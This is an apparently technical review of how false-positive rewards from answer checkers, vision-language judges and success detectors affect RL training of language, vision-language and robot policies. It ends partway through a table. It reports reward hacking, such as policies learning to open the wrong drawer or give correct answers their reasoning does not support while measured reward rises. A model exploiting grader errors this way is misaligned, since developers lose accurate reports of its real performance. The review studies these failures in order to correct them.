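Ding and colleagues argue that flawed positives can help a policy early in training and hinder it later. When the model can't yet produce sound solutions to a problem, a flawed one may be the only rollout that earns a reward. Reinforcing it makes the right answer more likely, along with any valid steps in the rollout. Once the model can produce sound solutions, the same reward keeps flawed solutions competing with them.

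The evidence comes from a trial that preceded FAPO. The trial used Qwen3-32B to find flawed positives during training and gave them the same reward as wrong answers. On AIME 2024, the resulting policy improved more slowly at first than one trained with answer-only rewards, but finished clearly ahead.

The trial supports the claim that flawed positives speed up early learning. It is weaker support for tolerating them, since the policy that was never rewarded for them ended up better. In a later comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model, lower rewards for flawed positives also gave better results. The model scored 32.1 with answer-only rewards, which give a flawed positive the full 1. It scored 34.6 when a flawed positive earned 1/3, 36.8 when it earned the default 0, and 39.6 when it earned −1/3. The comparison did not test −1, the value used in the early trial. It is therefore still unclear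 whether FAPO's early leniency improves the final policy or only speeds up learning.

The kind of flaw probably matters too. A model can learn a lot from a solution with nine good steps and one slip that a later line corrects, but only the answer from a bare guess. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on solutions close to the first kind. They began some solutions with a deliberately wrong step, let the model continue, and rewarded only the final answer. Any of these solutions that earned a reward still contained an invalid step, so it would count as a flawed positive under the strict definition.

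Training on the wrong steps did no visible harm. The model solved 41% of 100 ordinary problems, the same as a model trained without those steps. On 100 problems that began with an error, it solved 24%, compared with 19% for the other model and 20% before training. Amjith and colleagues conclude that training on flawed reasoning teaches a model to recover from errors, but a five-point gap on 100 problems is within sampling error. Their model also didn't write the wrong steps itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether rewarding a policy's own flawed solutions makes it produce more of them.

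There is some evidence that answer-only rewards improve reasoning despite false positives. In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model with rewards based only on its final answers, and sorted its failures on a visual mathematics test into reasoning errors and perception errors. Reasoning errors fell substantially after training.

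Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, examined right answers and found a less encouraging result. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with rewards based only on the final answer, then tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. A language model judged whether each rollout's final answer matched the conclusion of its reasoning. In one mismatch, the reasoning concluded −11 but the final answer was 10, which was correct and would have earned the reward.

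Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6% during training, but correct answers that the reasoning did not support rose from 1.7% to 6.2% of all answers. The share of answers that were both correct and supported by the reasoning only rose from 47.3% to 47.4%, so by this measure, almost all of the improvement came from answers that the model's reasoning didn't justify.

These findings are compatible, because a model can make fewer reasoning errors when it fails and still give more unsupported correct answers, which a classification of failures would not include. The result of Jia and colleagues also does not contradict the flat 30% share in the FAPO study, because a mismatch between reasoning and answer is only one kind of flaw, and the models and tasks were different.

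Jia and colleagues then tried three ways of rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer, all on the same starting model.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Accuracy without unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Answer plus a score for every step | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Answer plus a judge's score for each rollout | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Answer plus a judge's ranking of correct rollouts | 55.9% | 54.7% |

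Scoring every step helped early in training, but the benefit faded as the policy's outputs changed, and the final model was hardly more accurate than the untrained one. Having a judge rank all the correct rollouts for a question worked best. Their rewards range from 0.5 for the worst to 1.5 for the best, and wrong answers get 0.

This has an effect similar to FAPO's penalty. The rewards of the correct rollouts average 1, so the group's mean reward equals the fraction that are correct. If more than half are correct, the correct rollout ranked alone in last place gets less than the mean, so training discourages it despite its right answer. This method doesn't need a detector for flawed solutions, but it can also discourage the worst of several good solutions unless the judge ranks them as tied.

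The judge in this ranking receives only text. It can detect that −11 and 10 don't match, but if the model misreads a diagram and reasons consistently from the misreading, the text may show no sign of the error.

### Right answers from misread images

*Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometry example of a right answer based on a misread diagram. A model based its solution on a right triangle that does not exist in the diagram, but guessed the right answer. After training that rewarded only the final answer, the model still got the answer right, but its solution referred to a line segment that wasn't in the diagram.

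The reward has to train both the vision and language parts of the model. In most current designs, a vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a small module called a projector translates them for a language model, which writes the answer. Cho, Park and Park (2026) point out in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* that GRPO updates all three with one advantage, based only on the answer. Reading the image and answering the question can each be right or wrong, so scoring them separately gives four cases.

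| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Image read correctly** | training reinforces good perception | training discourages good perception because the reasoning failed |
| **Image misread** | training reinforces bad perception | training discourages bad perception |

The bottom-left cell is the visual flawed positive. The top-right cell is the opposite error, and it gives the vision encoder an equally misleading training signal.

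Rewarding only the final answer favours accurate perception, but weakly. Cho and colleagues had a vision-language model judge whether rollouts had read the diagram correctly, then compared the share of correct readings in each group with the share of positive advantages. Under answer-only GRPO, the two shares had a correlation of 0.43 and differed by 32 percentage points on average.

Rewarding only the final answer may be too weak a signal to improve perception much. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, answer-only training reduced reasoning errors but barely changed the number of perception errors. Xiao and colleagues found that perception errors accounted for 68% to 78% of the failures they examined in two 7-billion-parameter models after answer-only training.

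Xiao and colleagues also tested directly whether training had changed perception, by comparing how two models read the images in 50 problems before and after training. For each model, the two versions differed in correctness on six problems, split 5 to 1 for one model and 4 to 2 for the other. McNemar's test, which uses only the problems where two versions differ, gave p-values of 0.22 and 0.69. The paper concludes that answer-only training fails to improve perception.

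That conclusion is stronger than a test on such a small sample allows. With six differing problems, only a 6–0 split could have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. A 5–1 split is a change of 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so it is consistent with both no effect and a large one.

Cho and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with answer-only rewards, once updating all its parts and once with the vision encoder frozen. The frozen version averaged 35.87% over seven benchmarks and the fully trained one 35.20%, so training the encoder brought no measurable benefit. Sampling error could account for a gap that small, so the result is not good evidence that answer-only rewards damage the encoder. The lack of benefit is consistent with earlier work in which models trained on geometry problems with the images blanked out still made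 much of the usual progress.

### Rewarding accurate perception

The verifier can check perception separately if the final answer is a poor guide to it. Xiao and colleagues added a reward for stating visual facts correctly. They took correct solutions from a stronger model and had a language model extract the facts that came from the image, such as "GE = 10". A manual check found 96% of these facts accurate. During training, a judge determines what fraction of the facts appear correctly in each rollout, and that fraction becomes part of the reward.

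The perception reward distinguishes between two rollouts with the same answer if only one read the diagram correctly. The one that misread it still gets the full reward for its answer and loses only the perception part. The judge compares each rollout with the written list of facts, without seeing the image, so a missing or mistaken fact in the list causes an error in the reward.

Zhang and colleagues' method, PEARL, checks perception before rewarding reasoning. It attaches a list of simple questions about the image to each training problem, written by GPT-4.1 and with short answers that a program can check. The policy answers the list five times. If it gets every question wrong in all five attempts, PEARL skips the main problem. Otherwise, PEARL trains on the problem as usual but multiplies every advantage by the policy's average score on the list, capped at 0.5. The policy also gets a separate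 reward for answering the list correctly.

PEARL's gate is very lenient, since one correct answer in five attempts opens it. The multiplier has a larger effect. If the policy gets 20% of the perception questions right, a rollout with an advantage of +2.65 counts as +0.53, compared with +1.33 if it gets half or more right. But all rollouts on a problem share the same perception score, which comes from separate attempts. If one rollout misreads the diagram and guesses correctly while another reads it properly and solves the problem, both get the same advantage. PEARL therefore makes the policy learn less from images it tends to misread, but doesn't identify which of its right answers depended on a misreading.

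Cho and colleagues' method, MSPO (Module-Specific Policy Optimization), rewards parts of the model separately. The projector and the language model still learn from the final answer, while the vision encoder learns only from questions about the image. A set of answers to these questions earns a positive reward if more than 70% are correct and a negative one otherwise. The size of the reward depends on how strong the evidence is that the model's true accuracy is above or below 70%. With five questions, getting none right gives about −1.0, while getting three right gives −0.49 because it is only weak evidence of accuracy below 70%. The encoder learns most from problems that the policy solves about half the time.

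On held-out geometry problems, the model trained with MSPO had more rollouts with both the image and the answer right than the one trained with GRPO, and fewer in each of the other three cells above. This method, too, still rewards lucky answers. The language model gets full credit for guessing correctly from a misread image, but the vision encoder no longer gets any.

The table gives average accuracy for the three methods. The PEARL rows cover six benchmarks and the others cover seven, so the PEARL rows are not comparable with the others. The Perception-R1 figures come from Cho and colleagues, who retrained it for comparison.

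| Method and model size | Before training | Answer only | With perception reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL, 3 billion | 31.8% | 34.8% | 39.8% |
| PEARL, 7 billion | 40.1% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| PEARL, 32 billion | 52.6% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
| Perception-R1, 3 billion | 33.6% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| Perception-R1, 7 billion | 40.9% | 42.0% | 41.3% |
| MSPO, 3 billion | 33.6% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| MSPO, 7 billion | 40.9% | 42.0% | 44.0% |

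Xiao and colleagues reported that Perception-R1 beat answer-only training, but in the retraining it did slightly worse. The retrained version learned from only 1,442 problems, because the lists of visual facts do not cover the whole collection, while the answer-only model learned from 2,101. This difference may explain the reversal, but the method's advantage is still not robust.

About a third of PEARL's gain comes from the gate and the multiplier, which limit what the policy learns from misread images. Zhang and colleagues added PEARL's components to the 7-billion-parameter model one group at a time. Training on the perception questions raised the average from 44.2% to 45.8%, the largest of the three gains. Changing the rule for discarding uninformative problems and dropping the penalty for drifting from the original model raised it to 46.7%, and adding the gate and the multiplier raised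 it to 47.9%.

Practice on these questions can help even without any reward for solving the main problems. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on geometry perception questions alone, its average rose from 40.1% to 42.4%. Answer-only training on the same collection reached 43.0%, and the full method reached 45.4%. The 3-billion-parameter model gained only 1 point from perception questions alone, compared with 3.5 points from answer-only training.

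MSPO's result depends on its settings and on which parts of the model the perception reward updates. Cho and colleagues tried 35 combinations of values for the 70% threshold and the strength of the perception reward on the smaller model. All of them beat answer-only training, by margins ranging from 0.05 to 2.0 points. When they let both rewards update every part of the model, the average fell to 34.0%, below answer-only training.

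The quality of the questions also affects results. PEARL's instructions allow questions that require a small calculation and questions that the problem text already answers. A model can get the second kind right without looking at the picture. Cho and colleagues excluded both kinds. When they trained MSPO with questions written to PEARL's instructions instead, the average fell from 37.2% to 36.0%. Zhang and colleagues found that longer lists with more visual detail did 2.4 points worse than short lists tied to the problem.

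Perception checks also produce false positives. About a third of the 6,628 training questions in MSPO have yes-or-no answers, so a model that can't read the diagram will still get about half of those right by guessing. Cho and colleagues balanced the two answers, which stops a policy from scoring well by always saying yes, but a single correct answer is still weak evidence that the model saw what the question asked about.

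## Vision-language models that reward an agent's behaviour

Developers use vision-language models to grade agents because it is hard to write a program that recognises success in camera images. Early systems measured how well an image matched the instruction. Many recent ones prompt the model to judge from a video whether the agent succeeded.

### From an image and an instruction to a reward

The early systems mostly used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and a sentence into another. Its training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The usual score for an image vector $u$ and a text vector $v$ is their cosine similarity,

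$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It measures how well the picture and the sentence go together, which isn't the same as whether the agent has carried out the instruction. A picture of a robot hand next to a red cup goes well with "pick up the red cup" before the hand has touched anything.

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned the similarity into a yes-or-no reward. They compared each frame with the requested goal and with a list of other goals, and converted the similarities $s$ into a probability,

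$$p = \frac{e^{s_{\text{goal}}/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_l/T}},$$

where the sum includes every goal on the list and $T$ controls how much small differences matter. The agent got a reward of 1 if $p$ exceeded a threshold. Suppose the requested goal has a similarity of 0.30, nine others have 0.25, and $T$ is 0.02. Then $p$ is 0.58. This score is relative, so a frame that shows none of the ten goals can still earn the reward if it resembles the requested one slightly more than the others.

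### Rewards for falling off a cliff

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) seems to have been the first paper to state explicitly that false positives are common while an agent trains on such a reward. (The Huang and colleagues who trained models with answer-checkers are a different group.) Its experiments used three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a character crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. In Minigrid, the agent visits objects in a set order in a grid of rooms. In Crafter, it tries to survive in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft.

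The agent follows a walkthrough one instruction at a time. At each step, it earns a reward for the similarity between its behaviour and the current instruction, and once these rewards add up to 2, the system moves on to the next instruction. An agent can therefore get past an instruction without carrying it out, for example by taking four irrelevant steps that earn 0.5 each. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on expert play from each game to score the similarity. Of the two reward models, Pixl2R scored only the latest frame, and ELLM- scored a stretch of recent frames.

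They trace the false positives to two weaknesses of cosine similarity. The first, which they call state entanglement, occurs when instructions have similar wording but different outcomes. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their vectors may be close although the actions lead to very different states. The second, composition insensitivity, occurs when missing or misordered steps barely lower the score. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn a high reward just for picking up the tool. An agent told to switch off a machine and then service it may earn as much for servicing it before switching it off.

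To test for these weaknesses, Huang and colleagues altered matching pairs of video and instruction by reversing the video or adding "do not" to the instruction. They also joined two tasks, then swapped their order or cut one of them in either the video or the text, but not both. The altered pairs still scored highly, even though the fine-tuning had included similar pairs as examples of mismatches. A high score is correct when the video shows both tasks and the shortened instruction asks for only one, so the negated and misordered pairs are better evidence of the weaknesses.

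The researchers also mapped where agents collected rewards during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to take a key and leave the room, it earned rewards over large parts of the room, even for falling off cliffs. Agents learned easy movements in a promising direction instead of the timed jumps that the game requires. For games without a fixed camera view, the researchers counted the steps between each reward and the agent reaching the goal. Many rewards came before the agent reached the goal, so they were false positives. In Minigrid, the reward model also often failed to detect that the agent had reached the goal.

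Tests on fixed data gave little warning of this. About 98% of the Crafter test pairs that the two reward models accepted were reportedly correct, yet agents trained on these rewards did badly. The 98% figure is doubtful, because the recall and F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) in the same table imply that only 62% to 76% of accepted pairs were correct, unless the researchers averaged the figures in different ways.

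### Worse than no guidance

The main comparison was with DEIR, an exploration method that does not use the instructions and rewards the agent for new observations. All agents used PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. The scores combine an agent's success rates on a game's subtasks, so they are not comparable between games.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from DEIR |
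|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| DEIR (exploration) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |

Agents with either vision-language reward also scored below agents with no added reward in all three games, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was small. This is stronger evidence of harm than the comparison with DEIR, because DEIR could just be a better reward.

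False positives are not the only possible cause. To isolate their effect, Huang and colleagues simulated instruction rewards from the game's internal coordinates in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, and combined them with an exploration reward. With perfect instruction rewards, every run reached the exit. When the simulated reward also paid a little for coming near a target, 73.3% did. When it paid for instructions in any order, only 16.7% did, because agents kept walking to the door, the last instruction, without the key that opens it. (A further comparison found false positives more harmful than missing rewards.)

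The simulations also show that following the walkthrough can slow an agent's learning. An agent with perfect instruction rewards and no exploration reward always found the exit, but it learned more slowly than an agent with only the exploration reward, which discovered a shortcut that isn't in the walkthrough. In Crafter, the walkthrough leads to a diamond but doesn't cover what to do when zombies attack. Some of the 49% and 41% drops are therefore probably due to the instructions rather than to errors in grading whether the agent followed them.

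### The argument about optimistic estimates

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why false positives should slow learning. They treat the reward as a heuristic $h(s)$, an estimate of the reward the agent can still expect from state $s$. A false positive makes the agent seem closer to the goal than it is, so $h(s)$ exceeds $U(s)$, the true value of the state under the best possible policy.

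The argument depends on a condition called pessimism. A heuristic is pessimistic if

$$h(s) \le \max_a \left( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[h(s')] \right)$$

for every state, where $r(s,a)$ is the game's own reward for action $a$, $s'$ is the state that follows and $\gamma$ is a discount per step. In words, an estimate must not promise more than a look one step ahead can support. Suppose the goal pays 1, the discount is 0.9, and the agent is ten steps away. The true value is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. If the grader scores a fall off a cliff as though the goal were two steps away, $h$ is 0.81. As long as the estimates for the next states are not too high as well, looking one step ahead gives at most 0.35, so this one error breaks the condition.

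The paper then uses an earlier theorem by Cheng and colleagues, which splits the policy's shortfall from the best policy into regret and bias. The upper bound on the bias has two parts. One grows when $h$ is too low in states that the best policy visits, and the other when $h$ is too high in states that the current policy visits. If the heuristic is pessimistic, the second part can't exceed zero. Without pessimism, it has no simple limit, because the policy may come to visit more of the states that $h$ overrates.

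That feedback loop is plausible, and it fits the agents that kept returning to the locked door. But a looser upper bound allows for slower learning without proving it. If one journey takes at most two hours and another at most ten, the second may still be shorter. The bound is also on the size of the shortfall, which the paper links to learning speed only by intuition. The part of the bound for low estimates grows as more rewards are missed, so the theorem doesn't show that false negatives are harmless.

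The formal argument has a more basic problem. An appendix defines the heuristic as $U(s)$ multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, so it can never exceed $U(s)$, even when the grader is wrong. The same appendix retains an earlier convergence proof, marked as deprecated after a reviewer found problems with it. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theory, but they don't show that every undeserved reward slows learning, since DEIR also rewards behaviour that fulfils no instruction, and it helped. One likely difference is that DEIR stops giving rewards once a situation is familiar, whereas the similarity reward reinforces the same mistake in every episode.

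### Paying once, and less for frequent signals

Huang and colleagues propose a reward called BiMI (binary mutual information) that makes three changes. It replaces the similarity with a yes-or-no signal, pays only once for each instruction, and pays less for instructions that the grader accepts often:

$$r = \max\left(\mathbf{1}[\text{score} \ge \hat q] - p(l),\ 0\right).$$

The bracket is 1 if the score reaches the threshold $\hat q$ and 0 otherwise. The discount $p(l)$ is the fraction of time steps, in episodes from the previous version of the policy, at which the grader marked instruction $l$ as fulfilled. If the grader marked "climb the ladder" as fulfilled at 30% of those steps, the agent receives a reward of 0.7 for that instruction, compared with 0.98 if the rate was 2%.

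The threshold comes from a calibration set of correct pairs and should accept at least 90% of them. (The printed pseudocode uses the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, which would reject most correct pairs, but the measured recall of 95% to 98% fits a lower threshold.) The 90% guarantee limits only false negatives, because the calibration set contains no wrong pairs from which to estimate how many will pass.

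| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R, original | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, threshold and single payment | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, original | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM-, threshold and single payment | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, full BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
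| ELLM-, full BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The gains were largest in Minigrid, where the score tripled for Pixl2R. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents now received little reward for falling off cliffs. But the full method lowered the Crafter scores by 15% and 12%. An agent there has to drink and eat repeatedly to survive, and the discount treats frequent signals for these necessary actions the same as frequent errors by the grader.

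The paper reports average improvements of 67% and 22% over the original vision-language rewards. BiMI alone scored lower than DEIR alone in all three games. The two combined scored clearly higher than DEIR alone in Montezuma's Revenge, about the same in Minigrid and much lower in Crafter, where the combination also scored below PPO with no added reward.

### An earlier study that saw no hacking

Baumli and colleagues reported a more favourable result a year earlier. They trained agents to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated Android phone, with CLIP as the only source of reward. The true reward rose with the CLIP reward. A gap between the two persisted, but the researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget. Across CLIP models from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, larger ones were more accurate on fixed data and trained better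 agents.

The two studies are compatible, because false positives can persist without reward hacking. Differences in set-up may also explain the results. Baumli and colleagues ended the episode at the first reward, so an agent could not collect repeated rewards for one mistake or carry it into a later instruction. Their tasks were also short, while the walkthrough for Montezuma's Revenge has 97 instructions.

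### Asking for a verdict, with a confidence threshold

Newer graders are usually success detectors, models that watch an attempt and judge whether it achieved the task. They can still make simple mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that ended an attempt holding a toy monkey above a towel. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt 5 out of 5, as if the robot had placed the toy. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

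One simple remedy for false positives is to accept an attempt only when the model is confident that it succeeded. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, used a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to select successful attempts for a robot to learn from. When they asked it for a plain yes or no on 40 hand-labelled attempts, it accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures (44%, 95% interval 22% to 69%), so about a third of the accepted attempts were failures. They then accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and report that this substantially reduced the number of false positives.

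A stricter threshold usually rejects more successes too, but that does little harm here. A video-generating model produced most of the attempts, 500 per task in each round, so the researchers could discard good ones and still have enough. The robot's average success rate over five tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8% after two rounds, compared with 75.2% for training on real successes alone. They did not train a robot without the threshold, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the threshold.

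Imagined attempts can produce false positives even when the detector judges the video correctly, because the video may show success where the same movements would fail in reality. Guo and colleagues replayed the movements from 20 failed interactions in a video model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations, and it showed 11 of them succeeding. After further training on the robot's own attempts, including failures, it showed only one succeeding. Changing the detector's confidence threshold would not have corrected the other ten, because the error was in the video.

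### How accurate success detectors are now

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested current models on two sets of videos of robot attempts. One set has 268 attempts by the SO-101 robot arm, and the other has 459 attempts from eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so guessing scores 50%.

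| Detector | SO-101 arm | Eight other settings |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Robometer-4B | 67.7% | 59.8% |

The preprint gives no separate false-positive rates, but a balanced accuracy of 77.8% means that the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 44.4%. If the two rates were equal, Astra would accept about 22% of failures in the eight other settings. If the robot also succeeded in only one of ten attempts, 72% of the rewards would go to failures. Under the same assumptions, the share would still be 39% at the 93.3% measured on the SO-101 arm.

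The actual split between wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected attempts may be different. Chen found that RoboJev often underestimated the chance of success in the other settings, which suggests that many of its errors there were wrong rejections. The comparison between models is also uneven, because the GPT and Claude models received four frames of each attempt, while RoboJev received ten, plus final views from other cameras where available. Nobody has yet measured how well a policy trained on RoboJev's verdicts performs.

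### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained robot policies on learned visual rewards and found an error that neither good accuracy nor a high threshold prevents. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and counted how often it failed and instead opened the upper drawer further. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Training reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
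|---|---|---|
| Rate before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of success | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A developer who checked only the success rate would have seen it rise. Robometer would also have passed an ordinary accuracy test. Given one random success and one random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. In most failures the agent made no progress, so they were easy to recognise and raised the overall figure. Robometer's scores seemed to depend on the instruction being about opening a drawer but not on which drawer it specified, much as in the case of the red and blue pills.

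A mathematical result for training with a penalty on drift explains why both outcomes grew. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the initial probability of a rollout $y$ with reward $r(y)$, the best policy under the penalty gives it a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is above the average of the rollouts it competes with. Robometer's average was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 for all attempts, so both were well above average. If every attempt earned exactly the average for its type, a $\beta$ of 1 would raise successes from 17% to 23% and wrong drawers from 14% to 18%. Wrong drawers don't need to outscore successes to become more common.

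A confidence threshold doesn't solve the problem of false-positive rewards. Robometer's published training procedure ends an episode as a success once the model's success probability passes 0.6. In one set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with only 73% of the successes.

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that developers can run before training. They collect 120 to 512 attempts from the untrained policy, label the outcomes, and test whether the reward model scores wrong-object failures above the attempts they compete with. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine of their studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, the check predicted a problem, and training on Robometer then raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20%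 to 69%.

Their repair changes the images before Robometer scores them. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position and renders the frames again. The upper drawer, which was already partly open at the start, then looks as if the robot had never moved it. On the untrained policy's attempts, this lowered Robometer's average score for wrong-drawer attempts from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. The repair needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policy can run on a real robot. In 120 trials per condition on a real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.8% after training on the corrected images. The evidence covers only two tasks in simulation and one on the real robot.

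### Agents that operate a computer

A screenshot can look right even when the task has failed, because the evidence may be on an earlier screen or in a file. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that was asked for one video and recorded three clips. Two judging models certified the run, but a verifier that inspected the device's media store found the error. In another case, an agent had to choose a park on a map, and two of three judges missed that a closer one had been visible 18 steps before the end. These are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

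Human labellers make such mistakes too, so a judge that correctly rejects a failed run can be marked wrong on a benchmark. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs from AgentRewardBench and found that human labellers had wrongly marked 8 as successes. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot and chose one with a mobile screenshot. The paper calls 8 in 30 (27%, 95% interval 12% to 46%) a false-positive rate, but the sample apparently contained only runs labelled as successes, which would make it a false-positive share.

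Scripts that inspect the state of the computer seem to make the opposite error, rejecting runs that succeeded. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports no false positives in a manual audit of every run that the test scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, accepted in its experiments. Among the runs the scripts rejected, two annotators found 37 and 35 successful ones, respectively. In one of these, the agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script allowed only names such as "Huashan Mountain.jpg".

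## What happens when errors are random

Random errors occur with a fixed probability, regardless of the output's wording or method, so a policy can't learn to trigger them. They can still slow training, and a verifier that makes enough of them trains the policy in the wrong direction.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (*Rate or Fate?*, ICML 2026 poster) worked out that the boundary for GRPO depends on Youden's index, $J$, which is the share of correct outputs rewarded minus the share of wrong outputs rewarded. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1, and a verifier that ignores correctness has a $J$ of 0, however many outputs it rewards.

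### From the reward to the chance of a wrong answer

Take a single prompt, and suppose that every output is simply right or wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers wrongly. As before, the verifier rewards a share $t$ of correct outputs and a share $f$ of wrong ones, so $J = t - f$. The mean reward $m$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ are

$$m = t(1-p) + fp = t - Jp, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{m(1-m)}.$$

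The first step is to find the average advantages. In a large group, the group's own mean and standard deviation are close to $m$ and $\sigma$. A correct rollout earns $t$ on average, so its average advantage is $(t-m)/\sigma$. For a wrong rollout it is $(f-m)/\sigma$. The mean cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves an advantage gap of

$$\frac{t-f}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

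The second step turns this gap into an update. GRPO changes the model's parameters, not its probabilities directly. In the simplest case there is one parameter, $z$, the log-odds of a wrong answer. A small increase in $z$ raises the log-probability of a wrong answer by $1-p$ per unit and lowers that of a correct answer by $p$ per unit. The average update weights these two effects by how often each outcome occurs and by its average advantage $A$:

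$$\Delta z \propto p\,A_{\text{wrong}}(1-p) - (1-p)\,A_{\text{right}}\,p = -p(1-p)\,\frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

Finally, $p$ changes by $p(1-p)$ for each unit of $z$. With a learning rate $\eta$, the probability of a wrong answer therefore changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Every factor on the right-hand side except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. If $J$ is positive, they become rarer until they vanish. If $J$ is zero, their frequency shows no systematic change. If $J$ is negative, they become more common until the policy gives only wrong answers.

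### A verifier that teaches and one that unteaches

Suppose two verifiers grade a policy that is right half the time. One rewards 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and the other rewards 40% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones.

| | Rewards 90% and 30% | Rewards 40% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Mean reward | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Average advantage of a correct output | +0.61 | −0.10 |
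| Average advantage of a wrong output | −0.61 | +0.10 |

The policy learns with the first verifier, even though a quarter of the rewards initially go to wrong outputs. With the second verifier, accuracy falls, but slowly, because $J$ is so close to zero. The fall from 50% to 10% takes about seven times as long as the rise from 50% to 90% with the first verifier. The mean reward rises from 45% to 49% during this fall, so a developer who watched only the reward would see a small improvement.

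Some real judges are close to the boundary. Cai and colleagues had a language-model judge grade 500 answers to competition problems from a 7-billion-parameter model, and counted 168 false positives and 81 false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite these counts as 33.6% and 16.2% for competition mathematics. Both percentages are shares of all 500 answers, so subtracting them from 1 doesn't give $J$. The counts imply that $J$ was at most 0.04, however many answers were correct. $J$ is highest if 205 were correct, in which case the judge accepted 60% of the correct answers and 57% of the wrong ones.

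### Slower, but by how much?

According to Rad and colleagues, when $J$ is positive, noise delays the final result without changing it. They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps with a verifier whose $J$ is 0.5 as with a perfect one.

That estimate is rough because the speed also depends on $\sigma$, which varies with how the errors divide between false positives and false negatives. The table gives training times calculated from the equation for three verifiers that all have a $J$ of 0.6. Each time is a multiple of the training time with a perfect verifier.

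| Correct outputs rewarded | Wrong outputs rewarded | From 1% to 50% accuracy | From 50% to 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 4.5 times | 1.3 times |
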